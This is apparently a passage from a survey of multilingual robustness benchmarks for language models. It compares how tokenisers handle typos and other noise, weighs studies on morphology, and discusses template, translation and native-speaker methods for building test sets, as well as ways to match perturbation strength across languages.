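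The next table gives relative drops. "Noise" includes typos, keyboard slips, lost spaces and errors from scanned text. The last column averages eleven groups of results, which also cover spelling, grammar, word forms, mathematical notation and decorative Unicode letters.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Text read (GB) | Clean accuracy | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
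| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 76% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 80% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 84% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 | 83% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 86% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Multilingual BERT | 110,000 | 446 | 83% | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 | 85% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 84% | 14% | 21% | 25% |
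| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 | 86% | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 87% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 | 88% | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 | 86% | 16% | 25% | 26% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 468 | 84% | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 85% | 14% | 21% | 27% |

A large vocabulary didn't protect a model from the edits. TokenMonster's performance dropped least, although its vocabulary is small and comes entirely from English text, and ByT5, which has no learned vocabulary, tied for second.

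Most of the differences in the ranking below TokenMonster are too small to trust. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version three times from different random starting values, and its average drop was 24%, 26% and 27%. Changing only the starting values therefore moved the result by up to three points, while the averages for all 13 tokenisers below TokenMonster span only five. XGLM's rank also depends on a single group of results. Its tokeniser first converts decorative letters to plain ones, so it lost 11% on them, compared with an average loss of 53%. Without that group, its average drop would be 23%, about the same as Gemma's.

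### Why TokenMonster and ByT5 lost less

Altıntaş and colleagues think TokenMonster's advantage comes from consistency. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello", "Hello" and " hello". TokenMonster uses the same token for such variants, and it looks ahead and revises its splits instead of always taking the first available piece. The same word therefore reaches the model in the same form more often.

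Another possible explanation is that small tokens are harder to break. TokenMonster's English vocabulary is of little use for Farsi, so it splits Farsi into 7.7 tokens per word, as many as ByT5 does. But GPT-2 and Phi-3 both split Farsi words into nearly five tokens and were no more robust than average.

A third possibility is that TokenMonster separates letters from their marks, so that *ş* and *s* share a base letter. That would explain why its score rose by 4% when people typed Turkish on an English keyboard, while the average model lost 16%. It doesn't explain the Italian result, where TokenMonster lost 17% when *è* became *é* and the average loss was 10%. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant relation between robustness and any of their measures of how finely or evenly a tokeniser cuts text.

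TokenMonster and ByT5 also had the lowest clean accuracy, and relative drops can make a weak model look better than it is. On clean English, the Llama version answered every question correctly and the TokenMonster version answered 88% correctly. Their relative drops imply that, after noise, Llama was still right about 85% of the time, TokenMonster 79% and ByT5 77%, so anyone choosing among the three for noisy English would get the most correct answers with Llama's tokeniser.

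In a side experiment, Altıntaş and colleagues used a method that converts a finished model's token probabilities into byte probabilities without retraining. This lowered the Gemma version's average drop from 26% to 17%, level with TokenMonster's, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 86% to 65%. Despite its smaller drop, the converted model probably answered fewer altered questions correctly than the original did.

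### Is noise worse outside English?

Across all 14 models, noise lowered scores by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues explain that the tokeniser breaks a damaged word into unfamiliar pieces, and that this does the most harm in languages with complex morphology. The 21% is an average of drops that varied widely between languages, and the edits weren't the same in each language.

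| Edit | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slips | 18% | 18% | 24% | 26% | 19% |
| Other typos | 15% | 23% | 17% | – | – |
| Spelling errors | 14% | 9% | 22% | – | – |
| Grammatical errors | 4% | 0% | 13% | – | – |
| Changed inflections | 12% | – | 7% | – | – |
| Colloquial wording | 16% | – | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Text in Latin letters | – | – | – | 55% | 60% |

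Keyboard slips are the only type of noise that appears in all five languages. They did more harm in Turkish and Farsi than in English, but no more in Italian and hardly more in Chinese.

Part of the overall gap comes from how Chinese was tested. Chinese text has no spaces to remove, so the test of lost spaces used Pinyin without spaces. Scores fell by 53%, the largest loss for any kind of noise. But Pinyin with spaces lowered them by 60%, so the change of script caused the loss, not the missing spaces. The test of added diacritics also put Chinese into Pinyin, with tone marks. Scores fell by 49%, but the marks themselves seem to have helped a little. Farsi kept its script in this test, and adding optional vowel marks still lowered scores by 41%.

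Technical notation caused problems for every tokeniser, even in English. All 14 models could complete a plain question about cubic metres with "volume". Only 8 succeeded when the unit was written in LaTeX, the notation scientists use for formulas, and only 2 when the exponent was also put in braces.

### Equal tokens, unequal text

The models were trained on the same number of tokens but very different amounts of text. ByT5 uses one token per byte, so its 100 billion tokens covered about 100 GB. With Gemma's tokeniser, the same number of tokens covered 471 GB. Altıntaş and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that developers usually set training budgets in tokens, and that giving every model the same text would mean training some for far more steps than others.

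To see whether it mattered, they trained four of the models again on identical text.

| Tokeniser | Average drop, same number of tokens | Average drop, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 22% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 | 26% | 25% |

They conclude that the patterns stayed the same and the text budget doesn't explain differences in robustness, but the figures can also be read as evidence that it does. Comma had been the most robust of the four models by four points, and it lost that lead when trained on the same amount of text as the others, for which it processed 170 billion tokens. Both the original lead and the changes are small enough to be chance. The control also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, which were trained on the least text and whose robustness most needs explaining.

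Vocabulary size also affects model size. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, point out that a larger vocabulary needs a larger table of vectors, so the 14 models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. They found that models with larger vocabularies tended to score higher on ordinary benchmarks, though the relation was statistically significant only in Italian. BLOOM, Gemma and XGLM ranked far apart despite having vocabularies of nearly the same size.

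### Larger models

All 14 models are small by current standards. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version at two other sizes and found average drops of 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion. They argue from this that the tokeniser matters more than model size.

That seems right for decorative letters and diacritics, since the largest model did little better than the others. But between one and seven billion parameters, the drop from noise shrank from 15% to 9% in English and from 24% to 14% in the other languages. No tokeniser in the main comparison kept this drop below 18% outside English, so making the model seven times larger helped more with typos than any change of tokeniser did.

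Results from published models are consistent with this. Altıntaş and colleagues tested 20 of them, none a current frontier model, and noise outside English lowered their scores by 16% on average. Aya Expanse 8B had the smallest drop, 7%, even though the model with the Aya tokeniser had tied for the largest drop, 25%, among the 14 matched models. A tokeniser evidently doesn't by itself determine how well a model handles noise, though Aya Expanse's drop may have been small partly because its accuracy on the clean questions was only moderate.

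Reading bytes does not guarantee robustness either. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, which read bytes but learn to group them into longer units as they go. The Byte Latent Transformer lost 23% to noise in languages other than English. The smaller version of Bolmo lost 23% to noise in English, more than any of the 14 matched models. Grouping bytes is also a kind of tokenisation, and a typo can probably disrupt the groups much as it disrupts tokens.

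### Does rich morphology make a language harder?

Models often do worse on agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish than on fusional ones such as Spanish. If long words with many forms are inherently hard for models, a weak result on perturbed Turkish text may be due to the language itself. If the cause is instead a poorly suited tokeniser or too little training text, a developer could fix it.

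*Morphology Matters* (2020) offered early evidence that the tokeniser affects how well models predict different languages. With byte-pair encoding, how hard a language was to predict depended strongly on its morphology. The dependence was weaker with Morfessor, which splits words into pieces closer to their meaningful parts, and models did better in most of the languages.

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, compared 1,989 small monolingual models across 252 languages, trained on matched numbers of tokens. They confirmed that models trained on agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. They then tested three explanations for this gap.

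- *The cuts fall in the wrong places.* In 22 languages, they checked how often a tokeniser cut a word at a known boundary between its parts. It did so in 66% of cases in agglutinative languages and 53% in fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation needs.
- *The tokenisers are inefficient.* Agglutinative text took 3.5% more tokens, but the number of tokens didn't predict perplexity. A measure of how evenly a tokeniser uses its vocabulary explained a small part of the gap.
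- *The models had less to learn from.* The same content takes up more bytes in some languages, up to five times as many as in English, partly because many scripts need two or three bytes per character. In a second set of models, whose developers had scaled the training data to allow for this, average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative and 133 for fusional languages. The difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.077$).

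Arnett and Bergen conclude that a language's morphological type does not make it harder for a model, and that differences in performance come from the amount of data.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute nearly every step. The second set of models also had different tokenisers, larger vocabularies and a different selection of languages, and any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages were in all three tests. A $p$-value of 0.077 doesn't show that there is no gap. It means that if there were none, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one repeat in 13.

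They also doubt that perplexity can be compared between languages at all. A Spanish question about playing chess could be translated as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". One of these might well be easier for an English model to predict, so whether Spanish looks harder than English could depend on which translation was chosen.

Poelman and colleagues' objection to the boundary test is the one that matters most for perturbations. Arnett and Bergen checked one boundary per word, usually the one after the stem. Turkish *arabaları*, "his cars" among other meanings, consists of *araba*, *-lar* and *-ı*. A tokeniser that splits it into *araba* and *ları* is scored as fully correct, even though it has fused two endings. When Poelman and colleagues checked the boundaries between endings separately in Finnish, tokenisers split words at 20% of them, compared with 37% of the boundaries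 after the stem. When they counted every boundary, neither type of language did consistently better.

One proposed alternative is to count how many different tokens occur next to a given token inside a word. The Finnish piece *kirj*, for example, begins the words for "book", "letter" and "library", each of which takes many endings. Tokens have an average of 7.1 such neighbours in Finnish and 2.1 in English, and the other European languages fall in between. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to guess, but the proposal doesn't yet include evidence that this measure predicts how well models perform.

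In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) take a middle position that fits the evidence better than either extreme. They say the effect of morphology depends on the tokeniser and the data, and report that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers make these comparable. But Arnett and Bergen's study is part of the survey's main evidence, so some of the doubts about that study apply to the survey too. There is also no reliable measure of how well a tokeniser fits a language. Lopardo and colleagues, whose team includes Arnett, compared 27 existing measures across 159 models and nine languages, and none consistently predicted performance.

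The results above are for clean text, but the 14 matched models also allow a small test on perturbed text. If rich morphology itself made typos more harmful, it should do so for a model that reads bytes too. The table compares English and Turkish for ByT5 and for multilingual BERT, whose tokeniser keeps many Turkish words in one or two pieces.

| Edit | ByT5: English | ByT5: Turkish | Multilingual BERT: English | Multilingual BERT: Turkish |
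|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slips | 19% | 13% | 24% | 32% |
| Other typos | 17% | 11% | 11% | 23% |
| Spelling errors | 6% | 10% | 15% | 41% |
| Grammatical errors | 0% | −1% | 3% | 22% |

Every kind of edit did more harm in Turkish with multilingual BERT's tokeniser, but only spelling errors did with ByT5, which processes text as bytes, and the difference was four points. A shortage of Turkish data can't easily explain this contrast, because ByT5 was trained on much less Turkish text than multilingual BERT. The results therefore suggest that the tokeniser is responsible, rather than Turkish grammar. However, the comparison covers only two small models and 40 questions, the edits differ between the languages, and ByT5's lower accuracy on unedited text may have hidden some of the damage.

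## Building test sets by translation, templates and native authorship

Native speakers wrote the altered questions in *TokSuite* by hand, which made the edits realistic but limited the benchmark to a few dozen basic questions. Researchers who want thousands of test items in many languages usually generate them with programs, often from English. These programs must produce grammatical sentences, because a model that fails on an ungrammatical question may be reacting to the grammar rather than to the change being tested.

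### Templates and their slots

CheckList generates test sentences from templates, which are sentences with slots, such as "{first_name} is {adj}". The tester lists values for each slot (e.g. *Michael* and *John* for the name, *busy* and *friendly* for the adjective), and the program produces every combination. Ten names and ten adjectives give 100 sentences. Testers often use templates for minimum functionality tests, which check one simple ability, such as recognising "This is a great aircraft" as positive. They can also swap the values in a slot to make an invariance test.

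English puts few restrictions on which values can fill a template's slots together. CheckList has a special rule for choosing between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but it can't make words in different slots agree. In French, "{first_name} est {adj}" produces the correct *Julien est grand* ("Julien is tall") but also the incorrect *Juliette est grand*, where the adjective should be *grande*. In Russian, the form of a noun depends on the numeral used with it, and the form of the numeral can depend on the noun's gender.

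| Number | "Pear" (feminine) | "Pineapple" (masculine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *odna grusha* | *odin ananas* |
| 2 | *dve grushi* | *dva ananasa* |
| 5 | *pyat' grush* | *pyat' ananasov* |

A template that combined the dictionary forms would produce *dva grusha* for "two pears", with both words wrong.

### Translating the templates by hand

In *XTREME-R*, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) paid to have six English question-answering tests translated into 49 other languages. Each test has a short passage and a question, such as "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?" Translating templates for such tests is cheap because a few hundred words yield thousands of sentences. The English material came to about 550 words, and the whole job cost $4,360.

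When the wording of a sentence depended on the word in its slot, the translators wrote a separate template for each case. Russian needed 1,043 words as a result. To limit the extra work, Ruder and colleagues used only men's names in three of the six tests, so those tests leave out much of the gender agreement that French and Russian require.

Some problems remained. Turkish adds an ending to a name to show possession, and the ending depends on the name, as in *Ahmet'in*, *Ali'nin* and *Umut'un*. Finnish names change too, and the paper's examples include *Mattilla*, although the correct form of *Matti* is *Matilla*. Gendered job titles were supposed to appear only with matching names, but the printed Bengali example calls Halim, a man, a waitress. One Japanese question was grammatical but odd, meaning roughly "Who is more not calm?"

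XLM-R was trained to answer questions in English only. Its average error rate on the tests was 24% in English, 23% in Finnish, 83% in Swahili and 100% in Wolof. Error rates on individual tests varied much more erratically across languages. On the test about comparisons, the error rate was 100% in Turkish and Basque and 0% in Georgian and Marathi. On the test that asks for a person's nationality when the passage also gives their job, it was 0.5% in Turkish and 100% in Marathi.

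A model that understood a language poorly would probably do badly on both tests. All-or-nothing results can come from the template, since one awkward phrase affects every sentence built from it. Scoring could also be the cause. Turkish expresses "than Ali" as *Ali'den*, and XLM-R answers by selecting part of the passage. If it selects *Ali'den* and the expected answer is *Ali*, the scoring program has to remove the ending to count the answer as correct, but Ruder and colleagues describe removing only articles. This can't explain the Basque result, because Basque uses a separate word for "than". Someone who reads the language would have to look at the model's answers to find the cause.

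### Extracting templates from machine translations

A cheaper method is to generate the English sentences first and have a machine translate them. But then a person has to check thousands of sentences instead of a few templates. K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual CheckList*, wrote an algorithm that turns the translated sentences back into templates:

1. It builds a graph in which each different word is a point, with an arrow from one word to another if the second ever follows the first.
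2. Where several short paths (with at most two words in between) connect the same two points, it groups the words on those paths as possible values for a slot.
3. For each sentence, it lists the templates that could have produced it by replacing some of its words with slots.
4. It looks for the smallest set of templates that covers every sentence. An exact search would take too long, so it repeatedly picks the most useful template.

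Suppose the translations are *Aujourd'hui Julien est seul ici* ("Today Julien is alone here"), the same sentence with *content* ("happy"), and two sentences about Juliette with the feminine forms *seule* and *contente*. A template with one slot for the two names and another for the four adjective forms covers all four sentences, but it also produces *Aujourd'hui Julien est seule ici*, which pairs a masculine name with a feminine adjective. Both names lead to the same point in the graph, *est*, so the graph doesn't record which name went with which adjective. The algorithm rewards templates for covering the translations and doesn't penalise them for also generating wrong sentences.

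K and colleagues compared four methods of making Hindi tests. Two people wrote templates from scratch, two translated the English templates, and two corrected the algorithm's output. The fourth method used the output uncorrected. The table gives averages for sentiment analysis and inference. The failure rate is the share of test sentences that a version of XLM-R trained on English misclassified.

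| Method | Minutes per template: sentiment, inference | Number of templates: sentiment, inference | Failure rate: sentiment, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 5.4, 4.7 | 17, 16 | 6.7%, 60.3% |
| Translated by people | 2.1, 3.7 | 44.5, 22.5 | 16.5%, 53.4% |
| Extracted, then corrected | 1.8, 1.9 | 86, 51.5 | 19.7%, 45.1% |
| Extracted, uncorrected | 0, 0 | 105, 54 | 19.3%, 48.4% |

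K and colleagues count a higher failure rate as a sign of a better test, because the test has exposed more of the model's faults. But the failure rate also depends on how the test was built. The same model failed three times as often on extracted sentiment tests as on those written from scratch, while in inference it failed more often on the tests written from scratch. If one language had native-written tests and another had translated ones, a difference of this size between them might have nothing to do with the languages.

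About a third of the extracted Hindi templates needed significant correction or removal. K and colleagues still recommend using uncorrected templates when money is short, because correction hardly changed the overall failure rate. In French, Gujarati and Swahili, the failure rates before and after correction correlated at 0.97 or more across six abilities. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the French rates ranged from 11% on one ability to 87% on another, and rates that far apart would correlate strongly even if each were wrong by several points. In Gujarati, correction reduced the failure rate for basic vocabulary from 39% to 29%. French and English differed by only about two points on average, so errors of ten points could easily hide or create a difference between languages.

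Translation errors can also pass a grammar check. The translator rendered "the service is poor" as *vah seva garib hai*, using the Hindi word for someone who lacks money. One template that the paper presents as correct contains an agreement error, pairing a slot for the feminine noun *udaan* ("flight") with *tha*, the masculine form of "was".

### Templates that keep agreement

*Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) extends CheckList so that one slot can take a grammatical feature from another. Its framework, M2C, uses the feature labels from UniMorph. In French, one template is "{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}", where the part in angle brackets gives the adjective the same gender as the name.

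The Russian number template needs links in both directions. With simplified labels and Latin letters, its opening ("On the table are ...") looks like this:

`Na stole {number.<fruit.GENDER>} {fruit.NOM.<number.NUMBER>}`

Suppose the program picks 2 and "pear". "Pear" is feminine, so the first slot becomes *dve*, not *dva*. The second slot takes the form of "pear" used with two in the nominative, which the tester has listed as *grushi*, and the sentence reads *Na stole dve grushi*. Later in the template someone eats some of the fruit, and the program subtracts to get the answer. The verb for eating takes its gender from that person's name.

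Some rules need features that UniMorph doesn't have. The Italian masculine "the" is *il* in *il treno* ("the train"), *l'* in *l'hotel* and *lo* in *lo studente* ("the student"), depending on the next word's first sound. Hlavnova and Ruder added a feature called STARTSWITH with three values, and testers can add others for their own languages.

The templates still need word forms. M2C can generate these in 55 languages with a program trained on UniMorph's tables. The program's accuracy exceeds 90% in many languages but is only 23% in Arabic, where a speaker would have to correct most of the forms, so generating them would save little work. Hlavnova and Ruder listed every form by hand for their own experiments.

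### One zero in Finnish

They tested five models in 12 languages, with 2,000 questions per template. All five are now old. The best was PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. The table gives its average accuracy over ten tests of negation, numbers, place, time and comparison.

| Language | PaLM 2 | Language | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.3% | Russian | 93.1% |
| Spanish | 98.2% | Arabic | 91.2% |
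| English | 98.1% | Finnish | 88.7% |
| Swedish | 97.0% | Slovak | 88.5% |
| German | 95.0% | Chinese | 88.3% |
| Italian | 93.6% | Swahili | 83.9% |

PaLM 2 averaged almost ten points lower in Finnish than in English, nearly all because of one test, conditional comparatives. It scored 0% on that test in Finnish and averaged 98.5% on the other nine. Without that test, its English average would be 98.9%.

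In a typical item, Ylvä would use the boat if it were newer and the bike if it were smaller, and the model is asked what Ylvä would use if it were less old. A model that chose at random between the boat and the bike would be right about half the time. A score of exactly 0% therefore suggests that PaLM 2 either always chose the wrong object or always answered in a form that the scoring program rejected.

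Two other results make the second explanation more likely. When the prompt included one solved example from the same template, PaLM 2's score rose to 86.9%, so the template and the scoring program can both work. The example would have shown the model which form of answer to give, though it may also have shown it how to find the answer. PaLM-L, an older model that scored 44.8% on the same test without an example, sometimes failed because it named the right object in the wrong case, answering *vene* ("boat") where the question requires the partitive *venettä*.

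Hlavnova and Ruder don't print PaLM 2's answers to this test, so the cause remains uncertain. If the answers were in the wrong case, the zero would be a fair measure of how well the model writes Finnish, but not of how well it understands it. The same problem occurs in Russian. Asked how many pears were left after Elena ate one of three, PaLM-L answered *dva* instead of *dve*, and this was scored as a failure although the subtraction was right. Scoring the content and the ending separately would avoid this problem. English tests rarely need separate scores because an English answer rarely changes its form.

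### Translating misleading sentences

In adversarial question answering, the tester adds a misleading sentence to a passage to see whether the model takes its answer from it. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, built such sentences from English questions. A parser finds the question word, and a rule turns the question into a statement, so "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?" becomes "___ is the oldest cafe in Paris". The gap is filled with a random name of a suitable type. The sentence is then translated and inserted at a random point in the passage.

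The tests paired questions and passages in every combination of seven languages. Multilingual BERT, trained on English questions, started with an average F1 score of 52.1, which here measures the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Such statements lowered the score to 24.8 when they were in the passage's language and to 7.5 when they were in the question's language.

The lower figure is hard to interpret as a measure of robustness to false information. In 42 of the 49 combinations, the question and the passage were in different languages, so the added sentence was the only one in the language of the question. The model was evidently more likely to answer from a sentence in that language. This is a weakness, but it wouldn't matter to someone asking a German question about a German text.

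Rosenthal and colleagues also left the statements' grammar uncorrected. For a question about which artist created a mural, the rule produced "The National Declassification Center artist created the mural". A translator has to guess what that means before putting it into Hindi or Arabic. Two native English speakers reviewed 100 English passages and correctly identified the added sentence, or recognized that there was none, 95% of the time, and 99% once they could see the question. Finding a sentence that doesn't belong is easier than answering the question without being misled. Nobody repeated the reviewers' check in the other six languages.

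Training the model on translated passages with misleading sentences raised its score on the strongest attack from about 9 to 56.9, almost its score on clean text. But the training and test sentences came from the same rules and translation process, so the model may have learned to recognise their style.

### Sentence pairs from annotated text

Translation isn't necessary if a language already has text with grammatical labels. *MultiBLiMP* takes its correct sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked each word's features and its grammatical relation to other words. It uses these labels to find a subject and its verb, then changes the form of one word to make an incorrect version. The correct sentences come from text that people wrote, so they don't sound translated.

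Jumelet and colleagues use counts to check that the changed form is really an error, but these counts can mix cases that follow different rules. A French participle agrees with the subject after *être*, as in *elles sont montées* ("they went up"), but not after *avoir*, as in *elles ont monté*. They accounted for the order of subject and verb but left finer conditions like this one to future work. Word forms were less of an obstacle than for M2C because Jumelet and colleagues collected them from the annotated texts where UniMorph had no tables, which added 61 languages.

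Agreement is also one of the easier parts of grammar. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes *MultiBLiMP* as fairly simple, since models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on its European languages. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, lists several other sources of minimal pairs, including translated English templates, examples from linguistics papers and ordinary text.

Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, used annotated text to build sentence pairs for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, while "She drinks milk anymore" is not, at least in standard English. Turkish *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* ("Ahmet didn't do anything") becomes ungrammatical if the verb loses its negative marker and becomes *yaptı*. These words are too rare for a fully automatic method, so the team built the set one language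 at a time. It has more than 12,000 pairs in 33 languages. They left out French because its negation is changing, with *pas* alone replacing *ne ... pas* in speech.

The same kind of pair can be much easier in one language than in another. Güven and colleagues trained simple models that only count sequences of up to five words. These models chose the right sentence in 89.5% of the Finnish pairs but only 52.8% of the Czech ones, and guessing would get 50% in either language. In Finnish, the words that show which sentence is right evidently tend to stand close together. Qwen3 8B, a modern language model, scored 79.5% on the Finnish pairs, lower than the simple models. Gemma 3 27B scored 95.0% in Finnish, 97.2% in Czech and 99.1% in English. A similar score in two languages therefore doesn't mean that a model has solved equally hard problems in both. Some sets are also tiny, with 13 pairs in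 Hungarian and six in Indonesian.

### Letting a language model write the changes

Templates and rules produce stiff sentences and can't easily make a formal sentence casual. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of changes to English test items, including typos, synonyms, passives, negations and a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.

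Four annotators then checked each modified text for the four classification tasks, in two stages. They first rejected texts that weren't fluent or didn't contain the intended change. For most kinds of change, 70% to 90% of the texts passed. GPT-4o had the most trouble with word-building, such as replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix. In the second stage, the annotators chose the correct label without seeing the original one, so Otmakhova and colleagues could update the label wherever the change had altered it.

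MORPHEUS-MULTILINGUAL lacked this second stage when it swapped the Russian coach and player. The stage also guards against replacement words that aren't true synonyms. The paper illustrates synonym replacement by changing "suspect" to "doubt", but "I suspect he lied" and "I doubt he lied" have nearly opposite meanings.

Their score counts every item on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $o_i$ is 1 when the model answers original item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the same for the changed item, then

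$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

The model in the earlier example loses 12 correct answers and gains 4 on 100 questions, so its $U$ is 16%, higher than either its attack success rate or its relative drop. Each kind of change had about 100 items per task, so one percentage point is roughly one item.

On a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5's results changed on 7.1% of items with typos, 9.5% with passives, 16.7% when two people swapped roles and 22.4% with negations. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural changes harm model performance more than corrupted spelling does. This may be partly because negations and role swaps often change the correct answer, so the model has to account for them, whereas it can ignore a typo.

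*FLUKE* covers only English. Otmakhova and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts it to another language repeat both stages of checking on a sample of tasks. Translating the instructions given to GPT-4o wouldn't be enough, because some of the changes have no direct equivalent. For example, one change turns "Billy beat Tommy" into "Tommy was beaten by Billy", but the Finnish passive normally leaves out who did the action. A model following the instruction in Finnish would have to drop Billy, which might remove the answer to the question.

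### What native speakers add

Tests first written in English can't cover distinctions that English doesn't make. Hlavnova and Ruder wrote four tests of such distinctions, each for a single language. In Swahili, people count the hours from about sunrise and sunset, so 10 p.m. is *saa nne usiku*, "hour four at night". One question says that Sadiki eats at that time and drives three hours later, and asks when he drives. The right answer is "hour seven". PaLM-L got 13.6% of these questions right and PaLM 2 got 69.0%. In Chinese, PaLM 2 chose the right counting word for objects 77.5% of the time.

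Native authors also choose different content. In the Hindi comparison, the people who wrote templates from scratch used Indian names, while the other three methods kept Western ones. But they wrote only about a sixth as many sentiment templates as the algorithm extracted, perhaps because they found it hard to decide how many were enough. Tests written separately in each language are also harder to compare, since a lower score in one may only mean that its questions were harder. *TokSuite* reduces this problem by using the same basic questions in every language.

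Even when a program writes the sentences, someone has to check that the edit had the intended effect. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to judge up to 30 sentence pairs each. The team chose a third of the pairs at random and the rest from those where models had most strongly preferred the right or the wrong sentence. In 9.6% of the judgements, the speakers reported that the two sentences didn't have the intended contrast.

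English did worst, at 30%, followed by German at 20%. In languages like Polish and Turkish, where words such as "nobody" require a negative verb, the rates were between 0% and 7%. English words of this kind often have a second use that needs no negation. Removing "not" from "You can't take any seat" leaves "You can take any seat", which is grammatical but has a different meaning. From at most 30 pairs per language, the speakers found two systematic faults in the English set. Güven and colleagues then changed the program's settings and generated the affected pairs again.

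## Matching the strength of a perturbation between languages

Even when native speakers have approved every altered sentence, the test in one language may contain more damage than the test in another. Suppose a passage takes 20 words of 5 letters in English and 12 words of 9 letters in Finnish. If a program puts one typo in 25% of the words, the English version gets 5 errors in 100 letters and the Finnish version gets 3 in 108. The share of words with typos is the same, but the English version has more errors in the same content.

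Real texts differ in the same direction. *Universality in eye movements and reading* (Liversedge, Olkoniemi and colleagues, 2024) used eight short English texts with Chinese and Finnish versions, which were translated back into English to check the content. The first two rows below give the paper's counts, and the last two show what a 25% typo rate would do to these texts.

| | English | Finnish | Chinese |
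|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,762 | 1,301 | 1,774 |
| Average word length in characters | 5.67 | 8.50 | 1.55 |
| Errors if 25% of words have one | 441 | 325 | 444 |
| Share of characters that are wrong | 4.4% | 2.9% | 16% |

### What each measure keeps equal

A tester can match languages on at least five quantities, and the choice affects how many errors each language gets. The next table shows how many errors the 12-word Finnish passage needs to match, on each quantity, the 20-word English passage with five errors.

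| Quantity, with its value in English | Finnish errors needed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed: 25% | 3 | Number of errors in the same content |
| Letters changed: 5% | 5 | Share of words damaged (42% in Finnish) |
| Tokens changed: 42% | 7 or 8, with one invented tokeniser | Amount of editing, which depends on the model |
| chrF: 0.92 | 5 | Whether the edits change the meaning |
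| Loss of human comprehension | Unknown without a test on readers | Number and kind of edits |

MULTYPO sets its typo rate as a share of words. This unit suits errors that people make once per word, such as a wrong ending. It suits typos less well, because someone who makes one slip in every 20 keystrokes will make about as many in the Finnish passage as in the English one. Words also differ in how much they matter. Some of the damaged English words will be "the" or "of", while Finnish has no articles and often uses an ending where English has a preposition. In Liversedge and colleagues' texts, readers' eyes skipped 35% of the English words but only 23% of the Finnish ones.

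Changing the same share of letters in each language accounts for long words, but it works only between similar scripts. Chinese generally needs fewer characters than languages in Latin script to express the same content (*A Bit of a Problem*, 2024), so each wrong character affects more of the content. If every character in the eye-movement texts had a 5% chance of being wrong, errors would damage about 25% of the English words, 35% of the Finnish ones and 8% of the Chinese ones.

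Matching the share of tokens that typos disturb equalises the change in the model's input. If a tokeniser splits the English passage into 24 tokens and the Finnish one into 36, and each typo disturbs two tokens, five typos disturb 42% of the English tokens. The Finnish passage needs seven or eight typos to match that. A model with another tokeniser would need a different number, so the two models could not be tested on the same text. Matching on tokens also hides real disadvantages. If a tokeniser breaks up Turkish words at the slightest typo, a tester who compensates by using fewer typos in Turkish will miss a problem that Turkish users will notice.

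A related measure is the compression rate, the number of characters per token, which Clouâtre and colleagues recorded for their shuffled texts. It falls when scrambling letters splits words into more tokens, but shuffling whole subwords leaves it unchanged, even if the result is unreadable.

chrF needs no tokeniser and no list of words, so it works in almost any script. With spaces, both example passages have 119 characters and therefore 118 pairs of neighbouring characters. A wrong letter usually breaks two pairs. Five errors in English leave 108 pairs intact, for a chrF of 0.92, and three in Finnish leave 112, for a chrF of 0.95. But chrF doesn't reflect meaning, and for reordered text a tester also needs the displacement measure.

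### How well people read damaged text

A robustness test assumes that a person could still answer the question, so the loss of human comprehension is the most relevant measure. It is also the most expensive to obtain, and the number of edits does not determine it. Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, flashed sentences one word at a time to Hebrew-English bilinguals and asked them to repeat the words. Swapped letters made little difference to their performance in English but greatly reduced it in Hebrew.

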